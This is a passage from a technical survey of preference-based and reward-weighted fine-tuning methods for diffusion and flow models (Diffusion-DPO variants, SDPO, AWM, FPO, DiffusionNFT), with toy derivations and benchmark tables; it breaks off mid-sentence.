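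Moving the mean from 0 to 3 multiplies the probability of the preferred output by 0.22 and that of the rejected output by 0.05. The lost probability goes to outputs near 3, which nobody compared with anything. The dataset contains only 0.5 and 1, so it can't show whether people simply like larger numbers and would find those outputs excellent. Language models have the same problem. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) calls it probability displacement, the tendency of DPO to push the probabilities of both responses toward zero.

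*Beyond Binary Preference* (2026) attributes the instability to the squared error, whose gradient shrinks as the model approaches the minimum for the preferred output and grows as it moves away from the minimum for the rejected one. At a mean of 3 in the example, the preferred output pulls the mean back with a strength of 1, but the rejected output pushes it further away with a strength of 1.25. The paper replaces the rejected term with one whose gradient stays balanced with the preferred term's.

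### Scaling down the rejected output's gradient

In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues tracked the losses on preferred and rejected images while they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic with Diffusion-DPO. The margin grew as intended over 2,000 steps, but both losses tended to rise. PickScore and another preference score improved early, then levelled off or fell with longer training, and the images developed saturated colours and odd textures.

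The Diffusion-DPO model had a higher PickScore than the model it started from (21.31, up from 20.88), even though its loss on the dataset's preferred images rose. A rising loss on those images is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't directly measure how the model's own images look.

Their repair, SDPO, multiplies the rejected output's gradient by a factor λ, which the training code recalculates at every step. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the losses on the preferred and rejected outputs. An update of size η changes the parameters by −η·(g⁺ − λ·g⁻). To first order, this changes the preferred loss by

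−η·(‖g⁺‖² − λ·g⁺·g⁻)

where g⁺·g⁻ is the dot product of the two gradients. If the dot product is zero or negative, the preferred loss does not rise for any λ, because raising the rejected loss either lowers the preferred loss too or leaves it alone. If the dot product is positive, pushing up the rejected loss also pushes up the preferred one, and λ must satisfy

λ ≤ ‖g⁺‖² / (g⁺·g⁻)

SDPO also keeps λ between 0 and 1, so the rejected output never counts for more than it does in Diffusion-DPO. When the mean in the Gaussian example reaches 1.5, the gradients for the preferred and rejected outputs are 0.25 and 0.5, so the upper limit on λ is 0.0625/0.125 = 0.5. At that limit, the two terms cancel and the mean stops moving. Any smaller λ moves it back toward 1.

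Calculating these gradients over all of a network's parameters lengthened a training step from 183 to 314 seconds. SDPO therefore uses the gradients with respect to the network's output, which are its prediction errors on the two noised images. This adds only about a second to each step. Because the two sets of gradients differ, SDPO sets λ well below the calculated limit, at 10% of it for Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 40% for SDXL.

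The guarantee holds only for very small steps on one pair at a time, with the full parameter gradients. Actual training averages 2,048 pairs per step and uses the approximation that needs less compute, so the preferred loss could still rise occasionally. In the measurements, though, it fell early and stayed low. The rejected loss also fell, but by less, so the margin grew.

Much of the benefit comes from giving the rejected output less weight, even if that weight stays constant. Fu and colleagues found that a constant weight λ raised PickScore from 21.31 to 21.58, and an adaptive λ raised it to 21.74.

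### Capping the rejected term in robot training

*PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with robots. The researchers repeatedly collected new robot movements, ranked them by preference and trained on the results. Diffusion-DPO, one of their baselines, was unstable because the policy could improve its objective by getting worse at denoising rejected movements.

They stopped this by capping the rejected term. Write Δ⁺ for the fall in loss on the preferred movement and Δ⁻ for the rise in loss on the rejected one, both relative to the reference model. The new loss is

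−log σ(β·[Δ⁺ + min(Δ⁻, 0.02)]) + penalty on any Δ⁻ above 0.02

Once the rejected loss has risen by 0.02, raising it further brings no benefit and incurs the penalty, so only the preferred output can lower the training loss. In the Gaussian example, the training loss is lowest when the mean is about 1.07. However, the right cap depends on the scale of the losses, and the cap does not adjust to each pair as SDPO's limit does. The code also clips large gradients, averages the model's weights over time and uses the previous round's policy as the reference. Rho and colleagues report that these measures together made training much more stable, so the result does not show how much the cap contributed.

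PrefPI itself has no loss term for rejected movements. It trains one branch of the policy on preferred movements and another on all successful ones, then uses classifier-free guidance to exaggerate the difference between the two branches. In simulated tasks that required movements the starting policy almost never made, this consistently shifted behaviour further than the stabilised Diffusion-DPO did. On a real robot arm, it raised the height at which the arm carried an object from 10.7 to 19.8 cm after people had ranked 150 movements.

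### Changing how quickly updates fade

In *Linear-DPO*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) are more concerned that training slows too early. Diffusion-DPO weights each pair's update by s·[1 − σ(s·m)], where s is the scale β·T·w(t) and m is the margin by which the policy separates the pair. Since s is often around 2,500, updates are large and erratic unless developers use tiny learning rates, and the weight falls to nearly zero once the policy separates a pair even slightly.

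Linear-DPO drops the outer s and replaces the curve with a straight line:

weight = 0.5 − 0.2·s·m, kept between 0.01 and 1

The line fades more slowly than the curve only at first. At s·m = 1, the line gives 0.30 and the curve (without the outer s) gives 0.27, but at s·m = 2.5 the line gives 0.01 and the curve gives 0.08. The floor of 0.01 sustains training, since it exceeds the curve once s·m passes about 4.6. A higher floor led to over-optimisation in tests by Li, Xu and colleagues.

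They also move the reference model slowly toward the policy. After each step, the new reference is 99.5% old reference and 0.5% current policy. This keeps margins small, which again keeps the policy updating. A reference that moved faster, at 1% or 10% per step, did worse than a fixed one.

Neither change keeps the loss on preferred outputs from rising. The preferred and rejected gradients still have equal weight. In the Gaussian example, the mean would keep climbing at or above a fixed rate, whereas under Diffusion-DPO it would climb more and more slowly. Preventing the rise in loss therefore depends on stopping training in time.

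### Weighting errors by direction

Wang, Wang and colleagues propose a different cause of the damage. Realistic images occupy a thin, curved region of latent space. Some small changes to a latent, such as a slight change of pose, keep it within that region, while others move it outside and make the image look wrong. The ordinary squared error treats both kinds alike.

Their toy experiment trained a diffusion model on points on a circle in 32-dimensional space, with the right half preferred to the left. Diffusion-DPO moved points to the right, but many ended up off the circle.

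Their method, APO, replaces the squared error of a prediction with

R(δ) = ‖δ‖² + λ·‖Jᵀδ‖²

Here δ is the prediction error, and λ is a fixed strength unrelated to SDPO's factor. J is the Jacobian of the reference model's prediction, the matrix that describes how the prediction responds to small changes in the noised input. The second term gives errors more weight in directions where the prediction is most sensitive, which tend to lead away from the region of realistic images. The code estimates this term without building the matrix, by running the reference model again on a slightly perturbed input.

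This formula does not prevent the preferred loss from rising either. It also applies to the rejected output, where a larger error increases the margin, so it increases the benefit of making errors in sensitive directions there. In the one-number Gaussian example, R is a constant multiple of the squared error, so the mean drifts as before. The support for APO therefore comes from its experiments.

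On photographs from the COCO dataset, the FID of Stable Diffusion 1.5 improved from about 20 to 16.65 during APO training, whereas it worsened under Diffusion-DPO. APO's images for the same prompt also stayed more varied. Forty participants compared images from SDXL and preferred APO's in 78% of comparisons for realism and 76% for aesthetic quality. Training took about half as long because APO needed 900 steps instead of roughly 2,000. However, the results depend on λ. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.4 reduced PickScore from 22.01 to 21.43, below the 21.55 that the same team measured for Diffusion-DPO.

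### How much the repairs gain

All three teams that worked on images trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic and tested it on prompts from HPD v2. They also tried ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred images, with no loss term for the rejected ones.

| New method and measure | Before training | Fine-tuned on preferred images | Diffusion-DPO | New method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SDPO, PickScore | 20.88 | 21.68 | 21.31 | 21.74 |
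| SDPO, ImageReward | −0.05 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| Linear-DPO, PickScore | 21.03 | 21.76 | 21.44 | 22.13 |
| Linear-DPO, ImageReward | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| APO, PickScore | 21.04 | 21.74 | 21.55 | 22.01 |
| APO, ImageReward | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

Every new method beats Diffusion-DPO, but ordinary fine-tuning, which ignores the rejected images, also beats it in all six rows. For this model, the way Diffusion-DPO uses rejected images seems to do more harm than good, and much of each new method's gain over Diffusion-DPO only matches what ordinary fine-tuning achieves.

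Rejected images are still worth using because comparing two mediocre images can show which direction is better. Many Pick-a-Pic images came from weaker models than SDXL, so fine-tuning SDXL on only the preferred ones trains it to imitate worse pictures. In Fu and colleagues' tests, this lowered PickScore from 22.90 to 22.28, while Diffusion-DPO scored 22.88 and SDPO 23.08. The differences between preference methods are also smaller on SDXL. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, Linear-DPO reached 22.83 and Diffusion-DPO 22.71.

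The teams disagree about the size of SDPO's advantage. Fu and colleagues found that its ImageReward score was 0.45 higher than Diffusion-DPO's on the HPD v2 prompts. Wang, Wang and colleagues measured a gain of only 0.05 on those prompts, but 0.12 and 0.21 on two other sets. In their tests, APO beat SDPO in about 60% of comparisons, averaged over four automatic scores.

### Does the implicit reward predict human choices?

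Diffusion-DPO is supposed to learn a reward from people's choices, so the reward should predict choices outside the training data. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (Kang, Lim et al., 2025) tested this on 5,000 pairs from the Pick-a-Pic v2 validation set. A pair counted as correct if the improvement in denoising loss over the reference model was larger for the image the person preferred.

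| Model | Pairs ranked correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Diffusion-DPO, as released | 48.3% |
| Fine-tuned on preferred images | 50.7% |
| DSPO, a related preference method | 51.3% |
| Diffusion-DPO with Kang and colleagues' changes | 60.1% |

Random guessing would score 50%, with a standard error of 0.7 points. The released Diffusion-DPO model therefore ranked the pairs no better than chance, although its own images had a higher PickScore than the base model's for 78% of prompts. A model can produce better images through a general shift, such as richer colours, even if its changes in loss don't track what people liked about a particular image.

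Measurement noise may also have lowered the accuracy. The formula scores an image from one noise level and one noise draw, and if each score averaged only a few draws, the randomness would push accuracy toward 50%. But this noise would affect all four models, so it doesn't easily explain why one of them reached 60%.

Kang and colleagues' main change is to update the reference model during training by copying the policy into it every 32 to 128 steps. This resets all margins to zero, so every pair again has a strong influence. Without a limit, these updates ruined the model within one training run, because the reference drifted along with the policy and no longer constrained it. The training code therefore compares the reference's denoising loss on some preferred images with the original model's, and permanently freezes the reference once the two differ by more than a threshold (0.005 for Stable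 Diffusion 1.5). The loss on preferred images is also what rises under Diffusion-DPO, but this check limits it only for the reference, not for the policy.

The remaining changes give more influence to high noise levels, where a model determines an image's overall structure but implicit rewards are small. The training procedure samples those levels more often and multiplies their rewards by a larger factor.

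Kang and colleagues measured how much each change improved image quality. For each of five automatic scorers, they took the share of prompts on which it rated the new model's image above the base model's, then averaged the five shares. Diffusion-DPO scored 69.4%. Updating the reference raised this to 76.8%, and all the changes together raised it to 78.8%. Sampling high noise levels more often, on its own, gave 67.8%, which is lower than Diffusion-DPO. Simpler ways of letting the policy move further didn't work. Cutting β from 5,000 to 1,000 gave 69.5%, and a learning rate five times higher made the model collapse. The 60.1% accuracy is for all the changes together, so the experiment doesn't show which change improved the ranking.

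### Reward models built on a diffusion model's features

A diffusion network can also score images without using the denoising loss. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a reward model called DiNa-LRM from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. It adds noise to an image's latent and runs the network, and a small additional network then turns the internal activations from several layers into a single score. The score uses neither the network's final prediction nor the true noise, both of which the denoising loss requires.

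The researchers trained it on about 800,000 human comparisons from HPD v3. Their formula for the probability of a choice resembles Bradley–Terry but makes the comparison less certain as noise increases. If two images' scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring image has an 89% chance of being preferred at t = 0.4 and 71% at t = 0.9. This way, it isn't trained to make confident judgements about images that noise has mostly hidden.

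DiNa-LRM predicted an average of 71.5% of choices across four test sets, and 72.5% when it combined activations from three noise levels. PickScore averaged 69.5% on the same sets. HPSv3, a much larger model built on a vision-language model, averaged 74.8%. Two earlier reward models based on diffusion features scored about 62%.

These results don't show that features beat the implicit reward by 11 or 12 points. None of DiNa-LRM's four test sets is Pick-a-Pic, and one comes from the same source as its training data. Its accuracy at a single noise level ranged from 60% on one set to 82% on another, so the choice of test set can change accuracy by more than the gap between the two methods. The underlying networks also differ, since Kang and colleagues trained the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5 for their main experiments.

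When Liu, Yang and colleagues left the diffusion network unchanged and trained only the small network that reads its activations, accuracy still averaged 70.3%. A pretrained diffusion model's activations therefore already contain much of the information needed to predict people's choices. If the same is true of Stable Diffusion 1.5, Diffusion-DPO's implicit reward has near-chance accuracy because the method fails to bring that information into the denoising loss, not because the network lacks it.

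## How does an outside reward reweight the denoising loss?

PickScore and the OCR program each give an image a numerical reward. The simplest way to train on these rewards, called reward-weighted regression, is to have the model generate outputs, then fine-tune it on them with the ordinary denoising loss, putting more weight on outputs with higher rewards. Newer methods change the weight and the number of training steps per batch, but they keep the denoising loss.

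### What the weighted loss teaches the model

Give each output x₀ a weight w(x₀) that is never negative, usually exp(R/β), and minimise

E[ w(x₀)·‖v(xₜ, t) − (ε − x₀)‖² ]

over outputs from some distribution q, such as the reference model's. (The prompt is again fixed.)

Now take a single noised input xₜ. Many outputs could have produced it, each with its own target u = ε − x₀, but the network has to make one prediction v for all of them. The average weighted error is lowest where its derivative is zero:

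E[w·(v − u) | xₜ] = 0, so v = E[w·u | xₜ] / E[w | xₜ]

The best prediction is therefore the weighted average of the targets, a formula that Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GeMPO*, also derive. Compare this with an ordinary model, trained without weights on outputs from the distribution

p_new(x₀) = w(x₀)·q(x₀) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Its best prediction is the plain average of the targets. But given xₜ, each output's probability under p_new is its probability under q times w(x₀), up to a shared constant, so this plain average equals the weighted one. The two models make the same prediction for every input and noise level, and so they generate the same distribution. Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*, state this as a theorem.

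If q is the reference model and w = exp(R/β), then p_new is π\*, the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Reward-weighted regression therefore trains the model toward π\* without adding an explicit penalty or calculating any probabilities.

Suppose a model produces only the numbers −1 and +1, equally often, with rewards of 0 and 1. With β = 1, the weights are 1 and 2.72, so the new probabilities are 0.27 and 0.73. Consider the input xₜ = 0 at t = 0.5. It could have come from −1 with noise of +1, or from +1 with noise of −1. These are equally likely, and their velocity targets are +2 and −2. Ordinary training would predict the average, 0. The weighted average is

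(1·2 + 2.72·(−2)) / (1 + 2.72) ≈ −0.92

The sampler moves against the velocity, so an input that used to be exactly balanced now moves toward +1. With the deterministic sampler, starting noise above about −0.62 now ends at +1, where the threshold used to be 0. A normal draw is above −0.62 about 73% of the time, which is the correct proportion.

### An early use on text-to-image models

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 this way. They generated about 27,500 images from prompts that combined objects with counts, colours and backgrounds, and people labelled each image as a good or bad match. A small network learned to predict these labels, and its output, a number between 0 and 1, was the image's weight. To limit overfitting, the researchers added the ordinary loss on images similar to the original training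 data. They write their objective in terms of log-probability, but Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, describe the method as one round of reward-weighted regression on the denoising loss.

Using the reward itself as the weight, instead of its exponential, changes which features of its scale matter. An image with a reward of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with 0.1. Multiplying both rewards by ten preserves that ratio, but adding 1 to both reduces it to 1.7. With exponential weights it is the other way round. (Black and colleagues multiply the reward by their β instead of dividing by it, so a large β in their formula means strong weighting.)

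The choice of training images had a large effect on image quality, which the table measures by FID on COCO photographs (lower is better).

| Training images | Average reward | FID |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 0.43 | 13.97 |
| Labelled images only | 0.69 | 26.59 |
| Labelled and unlabelled generated images | 0.79 | 21.02 |
| The same, plus pretraining images | 0.79 | 16.76 |

The same network produced both the reward column and the weights, so the human ratings are better evidence. In half of the comparisons, at least seven of nine raters thought the fine-tuned model's images matched the prompt better than the original's. Generating 16 images with the original model and keeping the four with the highest rewards gave some of that gain without fine-tuning. When raters compared those selected images with the fine-tuned model's, at least seven of nine thought the fine-tuned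 model's matched the prompt better in 20% of comparisons, and at least seven favored the selected images in 10%. On image quality, they preferred the fine-tuned model's images in 3% of comparisons and the selected images in 20%.

### Is the substitution justified?

In reinforcement learning, weighting log-probability by exp(R/β) is justified because it approximately maximises the reward under a limit on the KL divergence. Black and colleagues object that the procedure is "not theoretically justified" for diffusion models, because the denoising loss is only a bound on log-probability.

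The weighted-average result answers much of this because it doesn't involve log-probability. It needs only a squared error, whose best prediction is an average. A network that reaches the minimum generates π\*, as it would if the true log-probability had been available, no matter how loose the bound is or which positive timestep weighting the loss uses.

Real training doesn't reach the minimum, though. A network with limited capacity has to trade off errors on different inputs, so a lower weighted loss may not mean a higher average reward. The number of outputs is also limited, and Ma, Gao and colleagues point out that exponential weights tend to concentrate on a few outputs and leave almost nothing for the rest. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the effective sample size is exp(−(s/β)²) times the number of outputs. This fraction is 37% at β = s and only 1.8%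 at β = s/2, where 10,000 weighted outputs are equivalent to about 180 equally weighted ones.

The result also doesn't cover methods that take a single small step per batch, since they never approach the minimum for that batch. For these methods, the gradient of the loss has to point in the right direction, which it does if the bound is exact. The gap between the log-probability and the ELBO is never negative, so where it is zero it is at its lowest point and its gradient is also zero. The ELBO-weighted loss then has the same gradient as minus the log-probability. Real networks have a gap, so single steps rely on an approximation and the objection still partly applies to them.

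### What repeated rounds change

Lee, Liu and colleagues trained on one set of images. The procedure can also alternate, with the current model generating fresh outputs and then training on them. Fan and colleagues prove that after N such rounds, if each reaches its optimum, the model's distribution is proportional to

w(x₀)^N · q(x₀)

With exponential weights, N rounds at β therefore have the same effect as one round at β/N. In the two-output example, the better output's share grows quickly.

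| Rounds | Share of the output with reward 1 |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 5 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

Splitting a strong reweighting into several mild rounds makes much better use of the samples. Suppose rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation s = 0.5. The effective sample size is then about exp(−s²/β²) times the number of outputs. For one round at β = 0.1, that fraction is exp(−25), so a single output would dominate almost any batch. Ten rounds at β = 1 lead to the same distribution, and the fraction in each round is 78%. Drawing new outputs each round also lets the model find good results that the original model almost never produced.

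Repeated reweighting has no built-in stopping point, because each round implicitly penalises distance from the previous round's model, not from the original. If one output has the highest reward, the distribution converges on it alone, however small its lead. With β = 1 and two outputs that start equally likely, a reward advantage of 0.01 gives the higher-scoring one a 99.3% share after 500 rounds. Meaningless differences in the scores can therefore determine what the model generates.

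Fan and colleagues saw this with Stable Diffusion 3 when the reward was a CLIP score. Without a penalty, their method and two others produced nearly identical images for a prompt. They prevented it by adding

α·‖v(xₜ, t) − v_ref(xₜ, t)‖²

to the loss, where v_ref is the original model's prediction. The average of this term limits the Wasserstein distance between the two models, which measures how far one model's outputs would have to move to match the other's. The penalty applies in every round, so it accumulates along with the reward. It has a price: on a CIFAR-10 task, raising α from 0 to 1 kept the model closer to the original but lowered the final reward. The evidence for restored variety on Stable Diffusion 3 consists mainly of sample images.

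Repeated rounds of fine-tuning can also ruin a model without any reward. McAllister and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on its own images, weighting them all equally. The images turned blurry with a guidance strength of 2 and oversaturated with a strength of 4, and after a few hundred rounds both runs had degenerated into abstract patterns. In theory, equal weights leave the model's distribution unchanged, but this assumes that the training images come from that distribution. These came from the guided sampler, so each round trained the model to imitate guided images, and the sampler then applied guidance again, which exaggerated its effects further.

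### Multiplying the loss by the advantage

Advantage Weighted Matching (AWM) replaces the exponential weight with the advantage and takes one gradient step per batch. In the main experiments of Xue and colleagues, each step works as follows:

1. The model generates 24 images per prompt in 14 sampling steps, without guidance.
2. The scorer rates them, and the code converts the rewards into advantages, using the spread across the whole batch.
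3. The code adds fresh noise to the finished images at several noise levels and computes the velocity loss ℓ on each.
4. The model takes one step to reduce the average of A·ℓ + β·‖v − v_ref‖², and the code discards the images.

The loss uses only the finished images, so any sampler can generate them. Images with below-average rewards have negative weights, but the weighted-average proof applies only when the weights are nonnegative.

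AWM is close to reward-weighted regression when A/β is small. In that case exp(A/β) is about 1 + A/β, so the exponentially weighted loss is roughly the ordinary loss on the model's own images plus an advantage-weighted loss. AWM keeps only the advantage-weighted loss. McAllister and colleagues tested the ordinary loss when they weighted every image equally.

The penalty has the same form as Fan and colleagues', though Xue and colleagues interpret it as an estimate of the KL divergence. They also use a different v_ref, computed with a moving average of the policy's recent weights, so the penalty limits how fast the model changes but not how far it eventually moves from the original.

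Xue and colleagues also offer a justification for the single step. Trajectory-based methods such as Flow-GRPO use the probability of each sampling step, which is easy to calculate. Xue and colleagues prove that, at the start of an update, the expected gradient for one of those steps equals the gradient of the advantage-weighted denoising loss at the same noise level, up to a positive factor. They ignore the error from finite step sizes and assume that the sampler's paths have the same distribution as the noising process's. This match between distributions is also the condition for an exact ELBO, so the proof doesn't remove the remaining objection.

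### Turning the loss into a probability ratio

Flow Policy Optimization (FPO), by McAllister and colleagues, adapts Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard method for training robots in simulation. PPO reuses each batch for several updates and limits how much they can change the probability of an action. FPO estimates that change from denoising losses:

1. The policy acts in the simulator, and a second network helps to estimate each action's advantage A.
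2. For each action, the code draws several pairs of a noise level and a noise sample. It stores them with the policy's average loss on them, ℓ_old.
3. At every update, it recomputes the loss on the same pairs, ℓ_new, and forms the ratio r = exp(ℓ_old − ℓ_new).
4. The update increases the smaller of r·A and clip(r, 1 − δ, 1 + δ)·A, where clip replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit.

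The ratio's gradient is −r·∇ℓ_new. Before the first update, the policy has not changed, so r = 1, the clip has no effect, and the gradient of r·A is −A·∇ℓ. FPO ascends this gradient, while AWM descends A·∇ℓ, the gradient of A·ℓ. Their first steps are therefore identical, apart from AWM's penalty, if they use the same advantages, noise draws and timestep weighting. AWM's code also writes the loss as a ratio, but it uses the current loss in place of ℓ_old, so the ratio always equals 1.

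The methods differ from the second update on. Suppose the old loss on an action was 0.50 and δ = 0.05.

| Advantage | New loss | Ratio | Effect of this action on the next update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | 0.47 | 1.03 | lowers the loss further |
| +1 | 0.44 | 1.06 | none |
| +1 | 0.56 | 0.94 | lowers the loss |
| −1 | 0.56 | 0.94 | none |
| −1 | 0.44 | 1.06 | raises the loss |

Clipping stops an action from changing the policy further once the loss has moved far enough in the intended direction, but the action can still correct a move in the wrong direction. This makes it safer to reuse a batch, which McAllister and colleagues did for 16 updates in one set of experiments. AWM uses each batch only once, so clipping would have no effect.

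The right limit depends on the scale of the loss, because r is an exponential of a loss difference. Across ten simulated tasks, FPO's average reward was 759 with the limit δ set to 0.05, 623 with 0.1 and 526 with 0.2. Measuring the error in the velocity instead of the noise lowered the average from 759 to 665. McAllister and colleagues suspect that the noise works better because its scale, unlike the velocity's, does not depend on the scale of the actions, so one limit suits more tasks.

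### A version for real robots

FPO was unstable on more realistic robots. *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (Yi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) introduced FPO++, which makes two changes to FPO. One is to form and clip a separate ratio for each noise draw. FPO averages the losses for an action before forming one ratio, so it clips all of the action's draws or none. FPO and FPO++ still have the same gradients when every ratio equals 1.

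For actions with negative advantages, FPO++ also replaces clipping with the objective

r·A − (|A|/(2δ))·(r − 1)²

which is highest at r = 1 − δ. Clipping merely stops pushing an action beyond the limit, and updates from other actions can carry it further. This objective pulls the ratio back, which keeps the loss on bad actions from growing without control.

Yi and colleagues tried 27 combinations of settings for FPO on four simulated walking robots, and none fixed its instability. FPO++ reached high rewards on the same robots and maintained them. When fine-tuning policies for robot arms, they turned off the special treatment of negative advantages because ordinary clipping worked better.

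## What happens when an output gets a negative weight?

When advantages are used as weights, below-average outputs get negative weights, and training makes the model worse at denoising them. Squared error has no upper limit, so nothing in the loss itself stops this from continuing forever. Exponential weights are always positive, so training with them makes the model slightly better at denoising even the worst output in a batch.

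### When the loss has no minimum

Suppose a noised input is equally likely to have come from two outputs. The good one has a velocity target of 1, and the bad one has a target of 0. With weights of 1 and −0.5, the loss for a prediction v is

(v − 1)² − 0.5·v² = 0.5·v² − 2v + 1

which is lowest at v = 2. The best prediction lies beyond the good target because moving further from 0 still lowers the loss after v has passed 1. With weights of 1 and −1.5, the loss becomes

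(v − 1)² − 1.5·v² = −0.5·v² − 2v + 1

and it has no minimum. Starting from 0.5, the ordinary average of the targets, training first moves v toward the good target. It then carries on past it in ever larger steps, because the slope keeps getting steeper.

The two cases differ in the sign of the average weight. As Ma, Gao and colleagues state in *GeMPO*, the weighted-average formula for the best prediction holds only if

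E[w | xₜ] > 0

at the noised input in question. If the average is negative, the formula gives the worst prediction instead of the best.

Advantages can't meet this condition at every noised input. They average zero over all outputs, so if their average is positive at some noised inputs, it must be negative at others. Low noise makes the problem worse, because it is clear which output a lightly noised input came from, and the average approaches that output's own weight. Even mild weights of 1 for a good output and −0.5 for a bad one fail at low noise, since their average turns negative once the chance that the input came from the bad output exceeds two thirds.

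*SIFR* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines what would happen if a sampler used the formula's prediction anyway. It proves that, when the overall average weight is positive and some technical conditions hold, the sampler never enters the region where the local average is negative, so it generates no outputs with negative weights. But minimising the loss does not lead to this prediction. The formula also divides by the local average weight, so the prediction grows without limit near the region's edge, where a network could hardly approximate it.

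### A floor under the weights

Ma, Gao and colleagues keep negative weights but limit their size:

w = max((R − ν)/λ, ℓ)

Ma, Gao and colleagues choose ν to give the weights a fixed positive total, whereas advantages add up to zero. λ sets the scale, and ℓ is a floor such as −0.3. This makes the average weight at a noised input less negative, so predictions diverge more slowly. The average is still negative at inputs close to a bad output, and they acknowledge that the loss can still be unbounded.

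Reweighting a policy by any increasing function of the reward, even one that is sometimes negative, provably does not lower the average reward. But with negative weights, the reweighted "policy" assigns negative probability to some outputs, which no model can do. This result therefore describes a target for training, not the trained model.

The experiments suggest that small negative weights help and large ones do harm. In one test, the reward had two peaks and the policy started at the lower one. None of three non-negative weightings got the policy to the higher peak in every trial, but allowing weights as low as −0.3 let it escape the lower one. Another experiment involved fine-tuning a diffusion model of DNA sequences to raise predicted gene activity.

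| Floor | Predicted activity |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (no negative weights) | 6.54 |
| −0.05 | 6.75 |
| −0.1 | 6.95 |
| −0.3 | 7.45 |
| −0.5 | 5.62 |

The results also varied far more at −0.5, with a reported spread of 1.13 compared with 0.03 at −0.3. Squaring the positive weights achieved part of the gain without negative weights, giving 6.77. On two simulated locomotion tasks, negative weights improved results only marginally.

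### A pull toward an earlier model

Advantage Weighted Matching uses plain advantages with no floor. Its stability comes partly from the penalty β·‖v − v_ref‖². The loss has a minimum only when the average weight is positive, and the penalty adds β to that average. In the example with weights of 1 and −1.5, the average is −0.25. With β = 1 and v_ref = 0.5, the total becomes 0.75 and the loss has a minimum at v = 1.33.

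Xue and colleagues set β to 1, so the loss has a minimum wherever the average advantage is above −1. An unusually bad image can have an advantage below −1, and at low noise the loss near it would again be unbounded. Taking only one gradient step per batch limits how far the prediction can move.

Liao and colleagues adjust the strength of the pull automatically. They set a threshold for how far predictions may move from those of a recent average of the model. The training code strengthens the pull when the movement exceeds the threshold and weakens it otherwise. They tested this method on three image models, each with four reward settings, and in all 12 combinations it matched or beat two earlier methods, including DiffusionNFT.

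### Two mirrored predictions

DiffusionNFT, by Zheng and colleagues, gives every squared error a weight of zero or more. It first converts each reward into a number r between 0 and 1:

r = ½ + ½·clip((R − group mean)/Z, −1, 1)

Z sets the scale, and an average image gets r = ½. The method then combines the current prediction v with v_old, the prediction of the earlier copy that generated the images, in two ways:

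v⁺ = v_old + β·(v − v_old)

v⁻ = v_old − β·(v − v_old)

These are mirror images of each other around v_old. With u = ε − x₀ as the velocity target, the loss is

r·‖v⁺ − u‖² + (1 − r)·‖v⁻ − u‖²

A bad image pulls v⁻ toward its target, and because v⁻ mirrors v, this pushes v away.

For the same noised input, suppose the good output has r = 1, the bad one has r = 0, and the old prediction is 0.5. If β = 1, then v⁺ = v and v⁻ = 1 − v, and both errors are zero at v = 1. If β = 0.5, then v⁺ = 0.25 + 0.5v and v⁻ = 0.75 − 0.5v, and both errors are zero at v = 1.5. A smaller β moves the model further because v must change more to shift v⁺ and v⁻ by the same amount.

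Multiplying out the squares shows why a minimum always exists. Apart from a constant, the loss equals

β²·‖v − v_old‖² − 2β·(2r − 1)·(v − v_old)·(u − v_old)

The reward affects only the second term, which is linear in v. The first term pulls toward the old model equally strongly for every image. Liao and colleagues show that this loss has the same gradient as a signed loss with weight β·(2r − 1) plus a pull toward v_old that gets stronger as the reward falls. That pull provides the stability, and the positive weights are another way of writing the pull.

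The optimum resembles classifier-free guidance. Let v_good and v_bad be the ideal predictions of models trained only on the good images and only on the bad ones, and let α be the probability that xₜ came from a good image. Then the best prediction is

v = v_old + (2/β)·α·(1 − α)·(v_good − v_bad)

DiffusionNFT works like classifier-free guidance, but it uses the difference between good and bad outputs instead of the difference between predictions with and without the prompt. Zheng and colleagues call 1/β the guidance strength. Classifier-free guidance requires two predictions at every sampling step, but DiffusionNFT trains the shift into the network, so sampling requires only one.

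The factor α·(1 − α) is largest where good and bad outcomes are equally likely, and zero where only one outcome is possible. If only bad images could have produced an input, the formula leaves the prediction there unchanged, whereas a plain signed loss is unbounded there.

Like guidance, the formula can overshoot. Zheng and colleagues use β = 1, or β = 0.1 for faster progress. At β = 0.1, the best prediction in the example would be 5.5. Training stays stable only because the model takes small steps and never gets near that value.

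*When Anchors Shift the Target* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that these pulls also distort what the model learns from good images. For a good image with a weight of 0.5, taken alone, the best prediction under DiffusionNFT with β = 1 moves only half the distance from v_old to the image's target. With β = 0.1, it moves five times the full distance. Under Advantage Weighted Matching with β = 1, it moves a third of the distance. Cao and colleagues prove that a pull whose strength is a linear function of the advantage cannot both make the loss on bad images safe and leave the targets of good images unchanged.

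Their own method therefore keeps the ordinary squared error for good images but replaces it for bad images with a straight line that matches its slope at the old prediction. The push away from bad images then has constant strength. In the example, weights of 1 and −1.5 give a best prediction of 1.75. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they report a better balance between reward and image quality than methods that shift the targets of good images.

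### Why training on good images alone collapsed

When Zheng and colleagues removed the v⁻ term from DiffusionNFT, rewards collapsed almost instantly. They conclude that diffusion models need negative examples, unlike language models, for which fine-tuning on good answers alone is a strong baseline.

Their own theory makes this result puzzling. It implies that

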